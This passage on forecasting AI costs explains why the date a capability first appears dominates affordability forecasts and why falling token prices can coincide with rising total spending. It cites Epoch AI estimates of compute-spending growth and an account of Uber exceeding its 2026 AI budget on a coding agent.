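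To predict when a new ability will be affordable, a forecaster has to estimate when it will first appear and how long its price will then take to fall. In the $100 example, the price falls to $10 in 7 to 18 months if algorithms keep improving. The estimate of when the ability first appears may easily be wrong by several years, so refining the price trend would do little to improve the combined forecast.

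Total spending needs a separate forecast too, because it equals price times quantity. If the price of a task halves and customers buy three times as many, they spend 50% more. They may also switch to harder tasks that were not worth attempting before. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing, for both training and serving customers, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over that period, every study of the cost of a fixed score found steep falls.

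Customers have had the same experience. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month, or $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. Even a correct forecast of token prices could have left Uber over budget, because the bill depended mainly on how many engineers used the agent and how much work they gave it.
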